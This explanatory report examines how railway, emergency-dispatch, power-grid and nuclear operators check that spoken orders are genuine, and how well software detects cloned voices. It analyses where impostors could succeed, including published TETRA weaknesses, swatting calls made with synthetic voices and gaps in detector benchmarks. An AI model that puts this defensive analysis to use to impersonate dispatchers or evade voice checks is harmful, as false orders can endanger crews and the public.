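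The EU rules then have the signaller decide whether the train can move. The train's computer may detect only that a message is missing, while the signaller may know from track equipment or other staff that the line ahead is clear. The signaller checks the route and issues European Instruction 1, usually by voice. The driver then uses an override function that lets the train pass the end of its authority. A spoken or written instruction of this kind takes precedence over lineside signals and the cab display, except that the driver must keep to any lower speed limit.

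An impostor's voice could be most dangerous at this point, because the impostor could persuade a driver to override a protection that is very difficult to defeat with a forged data message. The driver also expects permission to proceed, so the order would not seem strange. But the impostor would still need access to the radio network and need to know which train had stopped and where. If the driver called the signaller through the network, the impostor would also have to receive that call.

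The main physical protection against a false order is "running on sight", which means driving slowly enough to stop short of any vehicle or obstacle in view. This would reduce the danger even if the driver believed the order. The signaller may lift the requirement after establishing that the track is clear, which saves a lot of time on a long section. But lifting it also removes the driver's best independent check, so permission to go faster should require at least as much proof as permission to move.

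Voice radio can also fail. The driver must then report the failure to the signaller by any available means, and some trains can switch to a public mobile network. However, a call from an ordinary telephone number is weaker evidence of who is calling than one from a registered railway radio. It would be safer for the driver to call a control room on a number already in their official documents than to rely on an incoming call.

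Digital instructions could bring message authentication to these situations. EU rules already allow signallers to deliver operational instructions as data, and UIC (2025) described work on European Digital Instructions at a workshop that May. The driver would receive the same standard form on a screen, and software could check who had sent it before displaying it. This would work only if the link carrying the instruction was still available. If a radio fault had stopped the train, the signaller might again be able to give the order only by voice.

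## How do emergency dispatchers and crews know whom they are hearing?

Railway signallers and drivers belong to one system and have learned the same rules, but an emergency call centre also has to listen to strangers. A caller has no authority to order anything, yet a report of a shooting can bring armed police to a house within minutes. The police take orders from the dispatcher, so they need some reason to believe that the voice on their radio is the dispatcher's.

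Some hoaxers report an invented violent emergency at another person's address to provoke an armed response, a practice Americans call swatting, after police SWAT teams. In December 2017 a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead Andrew Finch, an unarmed man of 28, at his front door. A caller in California, later sentenced to 20 years in prison, had reported a killing and hostages at Finch's address. The caller had not needed to imitate anyone, because the people answering the phone did not expect to recognise his voice.

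### What a call-taker can see

When someone calls 911 in the United States, the call-taker's screen normally shows a telephone number and a location. For a landline, the location is the address in the phone company's records. For a mobile, it is an estimate from the handset or the network, and for an internet telephone it may be only an address the customer once typed in.

The call-taker can also see which line the call came in on. The network sends 911 calls to the centre responsible for the caller's location, but anyone in the world can ring a police station's ordinary number. In an August 2026 notice, the FBI lists an emergency reported on a non-emergency line as one sign of a possible hoax.

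The number on the screen is weak evidence of who is calling, because callers can "spoof" it, making the screen show a number that is not theirs, such as a neighbour's or the victim's own. The *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), by an industry group called the Public Safety Threat Alliance, describes a survey the group ran with APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff. Of the 766 respondents, 549 named spoofing as an obstacle to checking a call.

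### How phone companies grade a call

Phone companies in the United States use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make spoofing harder. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a Federal Communications Commission proposal for stricter rules, explains how it works. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a short digital record containing the calling number, the company's name, its digital signature and a grade of A, B or C. The company at the other end uses a public key to check the signature.

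The signing company also needs a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. Certificates expire, so the company has to show repeatedly that it is still entitled to one.

| Grade | What the phone company asserts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | It started the call, can identify the customer, and has verified that the number is the customer's | The same company provided both the line and the number |
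| B | It started the call and can identify the customer, but has not verified the number | The customer got the number from a different company |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | The call came in from abroad |

Emergency centres are starting to receive these grades as they move to next-generation 911, which carries calls over internet technology. *Using STIR/SHAKEN to Prevent SWATTING* (Kowdley, Straub and Fox, 2025) describes how the caller's phone company signs the call before handing it to the emergency network. A router in that network checks the signature, chooses the right centre and sends it the result of the check, which the call-taker sees on screen. The centre can sign its outgoing calls in the same way, so that someone it rings back can see that the call comes from 911.

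The system works only on internet-based networks, and any older equipment along the route strips out the signature. According to the FCC, local authorities have asked phone companies to deliver 911 calls in the new format for nearly 1,700 centres, but many centres will have a mixture of old and new equipment for some time.

### Why a good grade proves little

Phone companies grade their own customers' calls, and many give grades that are too high. One company gave an A to 3,978 of the robocalls that used a cloned voice of President Biden. The FCC also cites figures from Numeracle, a caller-identity company, showing that 48% of illegal calls had an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B.

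The FCC blames some of this on dishonest companies and some on vague standards, which let each company decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number. Resellers add to the confusion because the company that signs the call may know only the reseller, not the person speaking. The commission has proposed defining acceptable proof and setting a base penalty of $1,000 for each improperly graded call.

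These figures are mostly about robocalls, and grades for hoax emergency calls do not appear to be public. A rough calculation still gives an idea of what the grade is worth. Suppose that 90% of genuine emergency calls had an A, and that hoax calls had one as often as illegal calls do in Numeracle's figures. An A would then be more likely from a genuine caller than from a hoaxer by a factor of only:

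0.90 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 1.9

The lack of an A would be stronger evidence of a hoax, since 52% of hoaxes would lack one, compared with only 10% of genuine calls. But hoaxes are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 calls were hoaxes, about 1,004 calls would arrive without an A, and 999 of them would be genuine.

Stricter grading would help with spoofed numbers, but even a correct A proves only that the number belongs to the phone company's customer. It doesn't show who is holding the phone or whether the story is true. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes a 911 call from a woman in Lawrence, Kansas. Someone using her mother's number had told her that her mother was being held at gunpoint, and she had heard what sounded like her mother's voice in the background. Police tracked the mother's phone to her workplace, saw it start to move and stopped a car. The story was an AI scam. The woman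 believed what she told the dispatcher, so no check on her number or her voice would have exposed the hoax.

### Hoax calls with synthetic voices

Diaz reported for NPR in November 2026 that swatters increasingly use AI to create voices and sound effects, and that their calls are getting harder to detect. The number of these calls is hard to estimate because the United States has no mandatory national system for recording hoaxes.

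The best available numbers come from the APCO survey, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026. In the survey, 641 respondents (84%) reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year, and 68 of them reported more than ten. There were also 262 reports of AI-generated voices, equivalent to about a third of all responses.

The last figure is only a rough guide, because call-takers identified these voices by ear, from a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing. The true number could be lower, since a hoaxer reading from a script can also sound flat, or higher, since a good synthetic voice would have none of these faults. The respondents were volunteers, and APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes them as individual professionals, so colleagues may have reported the same call. A single survey also cannot show whether the calls are becoming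 more common.

Hoax callers have used computer-generated voices since at least 2023, when Vice listened to dozens of recordings from Torswats, a paid swatting service. Torswats could change what the voice was saying in close to real time to answer questions such as "what is your name?". A hoax caller needs only a voice that a call-taker will accept as a member of the public, and early speech software was apparently good enough for that. Imitating a known colleague in a live conversation is much harder.

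More recent hoaxes also include direct threats to the police. In March 2026 a caller with an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threatened to set off a bomb. But the Public Safety Threat Alliance considers recorded background noise far more dangerous than the synthetic voice. A call-taker who hears gunfire and screaming has less time to think and a strong reason to send help at once.

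### Why centres cannot refuse a doubtful call

Under FCC rules, phone companies may not block emergency calls to 911. Emergency call centres have a similar duty to respond, and the Public Safety Threat Alliance writes that their staff must treat each report as valid until they have definite proof that it is false.

Many genuine calls would fail a strict check. American mobile phones can call 911 without a subscription, but those calls have no ordinary number to verify. Convo, a company that relays calls for deaf people through sign-language interpreters, has told the FCC that its users' calls may receive a C, the lowest level of caller-ID attestation. Some people who cannot speak use a synthetic voice for all their calls, so even perfect detection of synthetic speech would not give a centre a good reason to hang up.

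But call-takers can ask more questions. A poster template from CISA (2024) suggests asking for the caller's full name and location, and asking why they did not call 911 directly and why there is no background noise. Hoaxers who have researched an address online may still contradict themselves when asked for small physical details. Other warning signs include a story that keeps changing, mispronounced local names, and a supposed mass shooting that only one person has reported.

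None of these signs is reliable by itself, and the FBI advises people to consider them together. A visitor may mispronounce a street name, a genuine caller in shock may sound calm, and violence at home may have only one witness. The question about background noise is also less useful now that hoaxers add their own sounds.

Ringing the caller back can expose a hoaxer who has spoofed a real number, because the call reaches the number's owner, who may know nothing about any emergency. Calling back is much less useful against disposable internet numbers, which have no fixed location and may not reach anyone.

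Somebody else at the scene is often a better source. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends that centres arrange contacts in advance with schools and corporate security managers, who can quickly check whether anything is happening. Kowdley and colleagues suggest that likely targets and the police could agree on code words. These arrangements suit institutions better than households, although private homes are the most frequent targets. Seattle's police have tried to fill this gap by letting residents who fear a hoax register their concern, which officers can see if a call comes in about that address.

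If doubts remain, the centre usually sends somebody anyway. Los Angeles dispatchers are learning to recognise hoaxes but must still send at least some officers, according to ABC7's *SoCal police see surge in swatting calls targeting schools, celebrities, hospitals* (2026). The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) advises centres to send responders, tell them clearly what is uncertain, and alert a supervisor. APCO International's *What Public Safety Telecommunicators (PSTs) Need to Know About Swatting* also recommends asking further questions, seeking verification and telling a supervisor.

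The warning to officers is probably the most valuable of these steps. Entering a house with weapons drawn requires much better evidence than going to the address. Officers who know that a report rests on one unverified call can watch the house, telephone the people inside or speak to neighbours first. This takes time that a real hostage may not have, but it would make a death like Andrew Finch's less likely.

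Centres are less prepared than this advice suggests. Many have no written procedure for swatting, so the response depends on who is on shift. They also miss patterns that would expose a hoax. In February 2026 a caller told police he had just shot his wife and gave the address of a games-company employee who had been swatted before. Someone had used the same phone number to make a similar call to a police department in another state, but each centre saw only its own call. In the survey, 445 respondents wanted a shared national database.

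### How crews know the dispatcher

Once the centre decides to respond, the dispatcher assigns a crew. The order often arrives twice, by radio and as text on a screen in the vehicle. The crew answer with their call sign and usually repeat the address. If a radio order doesn't also appear on the screen, they have a reason to question it. This check is weaker for officers on foot, who may have no screen, and for urgent changes, which dispatchers tend to say first and type later.

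A cloned voice could be more persuasive here than in aviation, because an ambulance crew may hear the same few dispatchers every shift and recognise their voices. Crews therefore benefit from a radio that provides evidence of a transmission's source that doesn't depend on the voice.

Emergency services commonly use two families of digital radio, Project 25 (P25), mainly in North America, and TETRA, which is widespread in Europe and many other countries. Both attach an identifier to a radio's transmissions, so a dispatcher's console can display "Ambulance 12" as soon as someone speaks. This is very useful when a crew member shouts for help without giving a name. But the radio supplies the identifier itself, so it can be false, like a caller ID number without a digital signature.

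Encryption offers more protection, because someone without the key cannot follow the conversation or easily join it. It still does not authenticate the speaker, because a group of radios normally shares one key. Encryption alone also does not stop someone from replaying a recorded transmission.

People also make mistakes with radio encryption. In *Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt*, a 2011 security analysis of P25 radios, Clark, Goodspeed and colleagues reported regularly overhearing confidential conversations between US federal agents who seemed to believe their radios were encrypting. The controls made it hard to tell whether encryption was on. Users who cannot tell whether their own speech is encrypted are unlikely to notice when an impostor's is not.

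Device authentication gives each radio its own secret key and uses the same kind of challenge and response as GSM-R on the railways. An impostor who copies only a radio's identifier cannot produce the right response. Unlike GSM-R, P25 and TETRA also let the radio check that the network is genuine.

P25 makes authentication optional and available only on systems where a central controller manages the channels. TETRA requires it in the highest of the three security classes in its original standard and leaves it optional in the others. An agency that buys radios of either type may therefore have no authentication. Firefighters inside a building often switch to direct radio-to-radio channels, which work even where the network's signal does not reach. These channels have no network to authenticate radios, so crews depend on shared keys, voices and what they can see around them.

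Once somebody reports a radio stolen, administrators can disable it remotely, provided that it is switched on and within range.

### Published weaknesses in TETRA

For more than 20 years, outsiders could not properly examine TETRA's encryption because its algorithms were secret. The Dutch security company Midnight Blue reconstructed them and in 2023 published five weaknesses, which it called TETRA:BURST. The most widely reported was that an algorithm for commercial users and some public services had an effective key so short that an ordinary computer could find it quickly. Most European police forces use a different algorithm without this fault, but some of the other weaknesses affected TETRA more generally.

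Midnight Blue described the short key as a backdoor. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for TETRA, rejected that word and said the export controls of the time determined the algorithm's strength. Whatever the reason for the short key, radios labelled "encrypted" can give crews very different levels of protection. ETSI has since introduced new algorithms and published the old ones so that other researchers can test them.

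In 2025 the company reported a problem that bears more directly on false orders. TETRA does not authenticate individual messages, so a skilled attacker could add false speech or data to a network. In some cases this was possible even when users had added extra encryption between their radios. Authenticating each radio as it joins the network does not prevent this. These were researchers' findings, not reports of attacks on an emergency service, but they give agencies good reason to ask suppliers which protections their network uses.

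### Intruders on emergency channels

Known intruders have mostly chosen easier targets. In 2016 a man in New York used police radio channels to make false bomb threats, threaten officers and falsely report officers in distress. The FCC proposed fining him $404,166 the following year. A false call for help works because colleagues rush to respond without checking, much as drivers must obey an emergency stop. It can also draw officers away from real emergencies and put them at risk on the road.

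In a more ambiguous case in Idaho in 2021, an amateur radio operator spoke on the channel of crews fighting a wildfire, called himself a "comm tech" and warned them about hazards at a radio site. He apparently wanted to help, but he had no place in the command structure, and a senior member of the fire team had to leave the fire to find him and tell him to stop. The FCC proposed a fine of $34,000. He had claimed a role that sounded plausible among people who did not all know one another, without copying anyone's voice or identity.

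Device authentication would have made both intrusions considerably harder, because neither man would have had a registered radio. It would also have made it harder for crews from other areas to join in, and impostors could also use any open channel kept for those crews.

Intruders on a radio channel can do harm without giving orders. During the 2020 protests in Chicago, strangers played music over police channels and kept officers from getting through. The officers needed another channel on which to reach a dispatcher. Proof of identity would not have solved that immediate problem, because nobody could have mistaken the music for a dispatcher.

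## How do control rooms in power grids and plants check a spoken order?

Staff in a power-grid control room deal mostly with a small number of other control rooms and crews, and often know the people there, whereas emergency call centres have to listen to strangers. Software does most of the minute-to-minute work, such as adjusting generator output, but people still use the telephone or radio for much of what falls outside the routine. Control room staff may ring a power station to order a cut in output, or tell a field crew which switch to open. Occasionally the call comes from outside the industry, as when an official warns a nuclear plant about a possible attack.

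Grid staff call this kind of command an operating instruction. *Communications*, a document from SnoPUD, a public utility in Washington State, quotes the industry's definition, which covers any command to change or preserve the state of equipment on the main grid. Discussing possible solutions to a problem does not count.

### Order, repetition and confirmation

Suppose a high-voltage line is overloaded, and the company that operates it wants a nearby power station to cut unit 2's output from 400 to 300 megawatts. The company's dispatcher phones the station and gives the order. The station's operator repeats it, and the dispatcher either confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the order again.

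This three-part exchange comes from *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4), a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces mandatory standards for the grid. The operator can ask to hear the order again instead of repeating it. If the operator does not reply or does not understand, the dispatcher must take another step, such as calling another station.

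Repeating an order back reveals when an operator has misheard a detail such as "unit 3" or "200 megawatts". The operator may use different words, which can show understanding better than an exact echo. Companies must also decide when an order has to include the time, and agree on names for the equipment where their systems connect. Otherwise, two people could confirm an order while thinking of different power lines.

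Repeating an order back does not catch a dispatcher's own mistake. A dispatcher who has chosen the wrong unit will hear that unit repeated and confirm it. Repetition also does not catch an impostor, and neither does a pilot's readback. The minimum protocol does not include a check of the caller's identity, although companies may add one.

The standard's stated purpose is to reduce miscommunication, so judged by that purpose this is not an oversight. *Communications Reliability Standards*, in which the federal energy regulator FERC approved COM-002-4, likewise describes a standard built on set protocols, training and yearly assessments.

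Operators follow the same protocol in an emergency as in normal operations. NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification* explains that only the enforcement differs. In an emergency, a single failure to complete the exchange is a moderate violation, or a severe one if it leads to instability or cascading failures.

NERC's *Comments Received* (2013), a collection of responses to an earlier draft, includes an objection that repeating an order could make a tense situation worse. Repeating an order takes several seconds, but correcting a misheard one can take much longer. The objection would apply more strongly to an identity check, which would delay every genuine order to stop a very rare false one.

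When a dispatcher gives the same order to many control rooms at once, the standard requires confirmation that at least one of them received it. If ten stations were on the call, nine might say nothing, so this kind of order gets less checking than an ordinary one.

### What operators know besides the voice

A private telephone line can provide some evidence of who is calling. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, electric utilities built private communications networks that carried voice between operations centres and staff in the field. If a line connects only two control rooms, the operator who answers knows which room the call comes from, much as device authentication identifies a radio, but anyone in that room could be speaking.

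Private lines also fail, and staff then have to use whatever works. In June 1998 a tornado cut every communication link to the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio except its owner's microwave link, which gave the control room a single circuit to the federal regulator. In a similar emergency at a grid control room, a call from an unfamiliar number would not seem strange, and operators might trust it mainly because they recognized the voice.

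Staff who talk every day may notice faults in a clone of a colleague's voice. If an order seems odd, the operator can call the other control room back. COM-002-4 does not require this call, so it depends on company rules or the operator's own suspicion.

A written switching plan is a better check for planned work. Before a crew repairs a line, engineers usually list every switch that staff must operate, in order, and a second person reviews the list. The control room and the crew both have a copy. The dispatcher gives one step at a time, and the crew reports back after completing it. An impostor's order would have to match the next step on the list, so it would do little that the crew had not already planned. The plan is much less useful after a storm, when dispatchers have to work out the switching as they go.

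SnoPUD requires crews to use the radio for this work, with the telephone only as a backup, and records both. Recordings settle arguments about what somebody said, and under COM-002-4 companies can use them to show that staff followed the protocol. Utilities now have an extra reason to protect these recordings, because they are also a large collection of operators' voices.

Telemetry, the measurements that equipment sends automatically to a control room, provides two checks on a spoken order. Before acting, the station's operator can compare the order with the state of the grid. A falling frequency means that demand exceeds supply, so an order to cut output would look strange. It could still be genuine, because an overloaded line nearby may be the more urgent problem. After the operator acts, the real dispatcher sees the station's output fall and can ring to ask why. Like radar in aviation,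 this second check reveals a false order only once it has started to take effect.

Telemetry is independent of the voice, but it is not always well protected. Some links between US control centres and power stations fall outside mandatory federal security rules, and some carry unencrypted data. An impostor with only a telephone could not alter these measurements. A group that could both impersonate a caller and alter the measurements would be much more dangerous, but also much rarer.

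### When an official rings a nuclear plant

Nuclear plant staff may have to act on a warning from someone they have never spoken to. Federal rules in the eCFR require companies that run US power reactors to have procedures for verifying the "authenticity of threat notifications" about aircraft, but do not prescribe a method. eCFR's *Procedures and guidelines* applies the same requirement to reactors licensed under a newer framework that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in March 2026.

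NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which introduced the duty, names the FAA, the North American air defence command, the police and the NRC itself as examples of who might send a warning. Plant staff cannot know the voices of everyone who might call from these organisations.

The NRC had been working for several years on how to verify callers. Its emergency telephone system could not show a caller's number. In 2006, a plant that received a warning had to make a second call to the NRC's operations centre to verify the caller, and the centre did the same when a plant reported an attack. Reyes (2006), in *History of the Emergency Notification System*, objected that these call-backs took time plant staff could have spent alerting local emergency services or protecting workers.

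Reyes, then the NRC's senior staff official, compared several replacements. The ten-year costs below add his estimate of the upfront cost to ten years of running costs, without adjusting for inflation.

| Option | What identifies the caller | Cost to the NRC over ten years | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication codes | Knowledge of the current code | Minimal | Not a permanent technical solution |
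| New digital telephone service | Caller ID | $2.35 million | Callers can falsify their number |
| Direct lines to each plant | The line itself | $4.16 million | One fault can cut a plant off |
| A separate government network, voice only | Caller ID on a closed network | $9.95 million | Another department controls its capacity |

Reyes recommended the codes, which the NRC could introduce within six months. The other options needed new regulations, which he expected to take two to three years, followed by another two years to install the equipment.

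The commissioners agreed that August, but warned that rapid changes in technology were a reason to avoid large capital investments (Vietti-Cook, 2006, *Staff Requirements*). The decision looks good 20 years later, now that callers can easily spoof numbers and clone voices.

NRC's *Inspection of Procedures and Processes for Responding to Potential Aircraft Threats* (2012) directed inspectors to check that plants validated every warning with the NRC's operations centre, whoever had given it first. A plant therefore needs a reliable way to authenticate only one organisation, rather than every police force or air-defence officer who might ring. The NRC preferred a code but also accepted a separate call to the centre. Inspectors also checked that control-room staff could reach the codes quickly and that only people with an official need had access to them.

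The rule also requires plants to stay in continuous communication with whoever is warning them, so that they know when to stop their precautions or speed them up. Some companies had asked to rely on periodic updates instead. The NRC rejected this for sources of threat warnings, but allowed a plant to stay in contact with the NRC alone when several sources were giving the same information. Keeping a line open should also mean that plants have fewer new calls to authenticate.

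A valid code does not prove that the caller has the authority to give an order. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2005) describes an earlier decision to let a few senior NRC managers give plants immediately effective orders, including spoken ones, but only when an imminent threat leaves no time to invoke the chairman's emergency powers. The authority belongs to particular positions and does not extend to people filling them temporarily. A genuine deputy who is well known to the plant and has the right code could therefore have no right to give the order while standing in for an absent manager. The operations centre must always know which of the authorised managers it can reach.

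Plants may use different methods today. The 2012 inspection instruction expired in 2015, and the NRC restricts access to its detailed guidance. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2024) found no known issues with that guidance and recommended no changes. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes broader changes to the agency's security rules, mostly in other parts of the regulations.

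The nuclear procedure would be hard to use on the grid. A plant very rarely receives a warning of an attack, so it can check every one. Grid dispatchers give orders throughout the day, and using a code for each would take much more time. A code might be worth requiring for unusual orders, or for any call on an unfamiliar line.

### How much one accepted order can do

Industrial sites also limit the damage that a wrongly accepted order can do. These protections exist mainly to guard against honest mistakes, and most work the same way whoever gave the order.

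An interlock is a mechanical or electronic device that blocks an action unless certain conditions are met. For example, it can prevent a worker from connecting a live line to earth, or keep a valve shut while the pressure behind it is too high. It blocks the action even if a voice on the telephone has convinced the operator to attempt it.

Interlocks stop only the dangerous actions that their designers foresaw. Disconnecting a healthy line or reducing a station's output is a normal operation, so an interlock would usually allow it. However, operators normally run the grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one large generator or line, so a single false order should not cause a widespread blackout. Several false orders at once might cause one, and so might a single false order that arrived when the grid had already lost other equipment.

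A permit to work protects people repairing equipment by recording what the job is, which equipment staff have isolated and who is in charge. Workers commonly put their own padlocks on the isolated switches, and the control room marks the equipment as out of service. If somebody then phones and orders the operator to switch a line back on, the operator has to wait until the permit holder has returned the permit and the workers have removed their locks, even if the caller sounds exactly like the shift manager.

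The permit system depends on staff knowing which permits are open. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The resulting leak led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. A genuine crew lost track of a permit at a change of shift, so a false message that "the work is finished" could also do harm. The control room should therefore insist on the permit itself.

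Operators carry out many orders by typing a command into a control system. The international IEC 62443 standards set security requirements for these systems at four levels, from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled, well-funded attackers. O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard* lists the identification of human users as a requirement at every level. For individual components, such as controllers and workstations, the requirements build up as follows:

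| Security level | Who is using the component? | What may they do? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The component identifies users, possibly only by role or group | Users can do only what their responsibilities allow |
| 2 | It can identify each person individually | Authorised staff can set the permissions for each role |
| 3 | It can also require a second proof of identity, such as a token | A supervisor can override the limits temporarily |
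| 4 | As at level 3 | It can also require two people to approve an action with serious consequences |

The standards require a component to have these abilities, but the company running the plant decides how to use them. Dual approval appears only at the highest level, and the standards reserve it for critical actions. Requiring it for everything would slow routine work, and waiting for a second person during an emergency shutdown could be disastrous. For similar reasons, the standards warn against automatically locking operators out of their workstations after failed logins. A draft amendment listed in ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) would change the clause on identifying users.

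These checks establish who entered a command, not who asked for it. An operator who believes a false telephone order will log in with a real account and pass every identity check, so the system will record the command as legitimate. Dual approval could stop the command, but only if the second person checks where the order came from instead of relying on the first person's word.

### Impostors on the telephone

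Telephone impostors have deceived industrial companies, but the known cases involve money or computer access. In 2019, for example, a UK energy company lost money to a caller who used a cloned voice.

A more damaging case involves Clorox, an American manufacturer of bleach and other household products. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, Clorox alleged that a caller posed as an employee in 2023 and persuaded its IT help desk, run by the contractor Cognizant, to reset passwords without proof of identity. By that account, the caller does not seem to have needed a cloned voice. Clorox says the resulting cyberattack disrupted production and cost about $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox had not hired it to manage cybersecurity.

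A control-room operator expects orders from only a few places and can check them against a plan or the state of the equipment. Help-desk staff, by contrast, answer calls from thousands of employees they have never met and routinely reset passwords. But a false operating order can have a physical effect within seconds, whereas someone with a stolen password still has to get from the office network to the equipment.

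A stolen password may be more dangerous in the long run than a faked order. A faked order produces one action, which the real dispatcher may notice and reverse. An intruder with a working account can return repeatedly and look like a genuine user each time. If the account gives access to a control system, the intruder also doesn't have to speak to an operator, who might become suspicious. A company that authenticates its dispatchers carefully but resets passwords for anyone who phones is still exposed to this kind of intrusion.

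Industrial Cyber's *US federal agencies urge critical infrastructure firms to take note* reports a warning from US agencies that criminals may use fake voices and videos to impersonate executives or gain access to a company's internal communications and operations. The warning shows that officials consider such attacks plausible, but it does not describe an operator who obeyed a false order.

It is unclear whether that has ever happened on a grid or at a plant. In July 2023 NERC told a congressional subcommittee that no customers in North America had lost power because of a cyberattack. That does not rule out a false telephone order, which might not count as a cyberattack or cut off any customers. Companies also have little reason to publicise such a call, and may mistake it for a misunderstanding between two control rooms. Somebody who became suspicious in time could discover the truth from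 a recording, but COM-002-4 normally requires companies to keep voice recordings for only 90 days.

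## Can software tell a real operator's voice from a synthetic one?

Checking an order against a switching plan or a radar screen can expose a false one, however convincing the caller sounds. Software can also examine the voice itself. A good clone may pass speaker verification, which looks for a particular person's voice, but fail synthetic speech detection. A human impostor using his own voice would fail speaker verification but pass synthetic speech detection.

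### Comparing a voice with a stored sample

Speaker verification begins with enrolment, in which a user such as a shift supervisor records some speech. Like the European aviation prototype, the software stores the voice as a list of numbers. Its neural network has learned from recordings of thousands of people to produce similar numbers for the same speaker and different numbers for different speakers. When a caller later claims to be the supervisor, the software turns the caller's speech into numbers and accepts the caller if their similarity to the stored ones is above a threshold.

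Researchers usually summarise the trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections with the equal error rate (EER), measured at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At an EER of 5%, the software accepts 5% of impostors and rejects 5% of genuine speakers.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth in a series of international challenges on fake speech. It reports that a standard verification system had an equal error rate of 5% when the impostors were other people speaking normally. This means that, with the system set so that both error rates were equal, it accepted 5% of impostors and rejected 5% of genuine speakers. The error rates were much higher when the impostors were synthetic voices imitating the target.

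In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) gave a practising forensic voice examiner 20 Czech recordings of public figures, some genuine and some partly or wholly synthetic. The examiner's software calculated a likelihood ratio for each recording, which compares how well it fits the claimed speaker with how well it fits somebody else. A ratio above 1 favours the claimed speaker.

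The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Four clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, scored 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7. The examiner did not flag the two highest-scoring clones as synthetic, despite knowing that the set contained fakes. The sample is tiny and the clones date from 2024, but the problem is general because the software measures resemblance, and a good clone resembles its target.

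This is one reason to take seriously the ban on voice comparison that NIST introduced for government logins in its 2025 guidelines. The guidelines' limit on false matches covers only impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. NIST accepts other biometric traits only alongside a physical device that the user holds, and for faces it also requires a check against fakes, but it does not accept voice even on those terms. The ban applies to voice as proof of identity, so it doesn't rule out software that warns of a possible clone.

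### Looking for signs of a machine

A synthetic speech detector does not need a sample of the supervisor's voice. Its developers collect genuine and synthetic recordings and train a classifier to separate them. Some detectors rely on hand-designed measurements of pitch and frequency, while others use the internal numbers of a large model trained on real speech. The classifier scores each new recording, and the detector compares the score with a threshold to label the recording genuine or synthetic. It can raise a false alarm by labeling genuine speech as synthetic, or it can miss a fake.

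In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) describes speech from an unfamiliar generator as a fundamental difficulty for detectors. A classifier trained on known fakes can become too specific to the software that made them. Some researchers therefore try to model genuine speech closely and treat anything else as suspect. King adds that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

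Detectors can also learn incidental patterns in the data. In two older ASVspoof collections, genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes, so software could score well without learning much about synthetic speech. The organisers trimmed such silences from the ASVspoof 5 test recordings.

### How detectors cope with new generators

The 2024 results from the ASVspoof 5 challenge are now mainly useful as a baseline. The challenge tested detectors on more than 680,000 recordings, including 16 kinds of fake that were not in the training data. Some creators had tuned their fakes to fool other detectors. The best equal error rate (EER), the error rate when a detector is set to accept fakes and reject real voices at the same rate, was 2.59% with outside training data and 8.61% without it. Two designs that had done well in earlier challenges had EERs above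 29%.

A detector with a low EER was not always ready to use. The organisers also calculated a threshold from how serious they assumed each type of error to be and the share of fakes they expected. At that threshold, the winning entry would have accepted every fake because its scores were on the wrong scale. Modulate, which sells a detector, says working systems rarely run at the equal-error threshold and advises customers to set their own threshold using labelled recordings.

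*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online. Three open-source detectors did little better than guessing, while the best commercial one was right 89% of the time. Even that figure may be too high, because the study labelled recordings of unclear origin as fake only if they had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Retraining on part of the collection raised the best open-source detector's accuracy to 86%, so outdated training data caused much of the problem.

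*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 detectors on 14 collections of recordings. AASIST, a widely used academic design, had an equal error rate of 0.82% on the 2019 ASVspoof data but 43% on recordings of public figures taken from the internet. Across all the collections, the best commercial detector averaged 3.05% and the best open-source one 13.84%.

Commercial detectors have improved quickly since then. In the 2025 comparison, Resemble AI's detector had an EER of 16.29% on the ASVspoof 5 recordings. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same leaderboard listed a Resemble detector at 0.45% by November 2026. Part of the gain may come from training on the test recordings themselves, since King warns that published test recordings can end up in the training data of later systems.

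Podonos, a company that evaluates speech software, reduces this risk by withholding the labels and its full list of generators. Its October 2026 leaderboard covers 28 detectors, tested at their default thresholds on 4,524 English clips. The clips average 4.8 seconds, about as long as a radio transmission. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that two versions of their company's detector, ARCAS, tied for first place with three errors each. The leader's error rate was 1.95% in May and 0.07% in October.

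Other products did much worse on the same clips. Pindrop's detector flagged 6.2% of genuine speech and missed 3.7% of fakes. Hive's missed 30.5% of fakes, and Reality Defender's flagged 53.7% of the genuine clips it accepted. Most of the freely downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63%, and Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* notes that one of them labeled every clip fake. A service that assumes other detectors match the leader could therefore buy one that is far less useful.

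Vendors also see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so the leaderboard may leave out some poor performers. The genuine clips come from three well-known collections, mostly of people reading aloud, which makes them an easier test of false alarms than hurried control-room speech would be.

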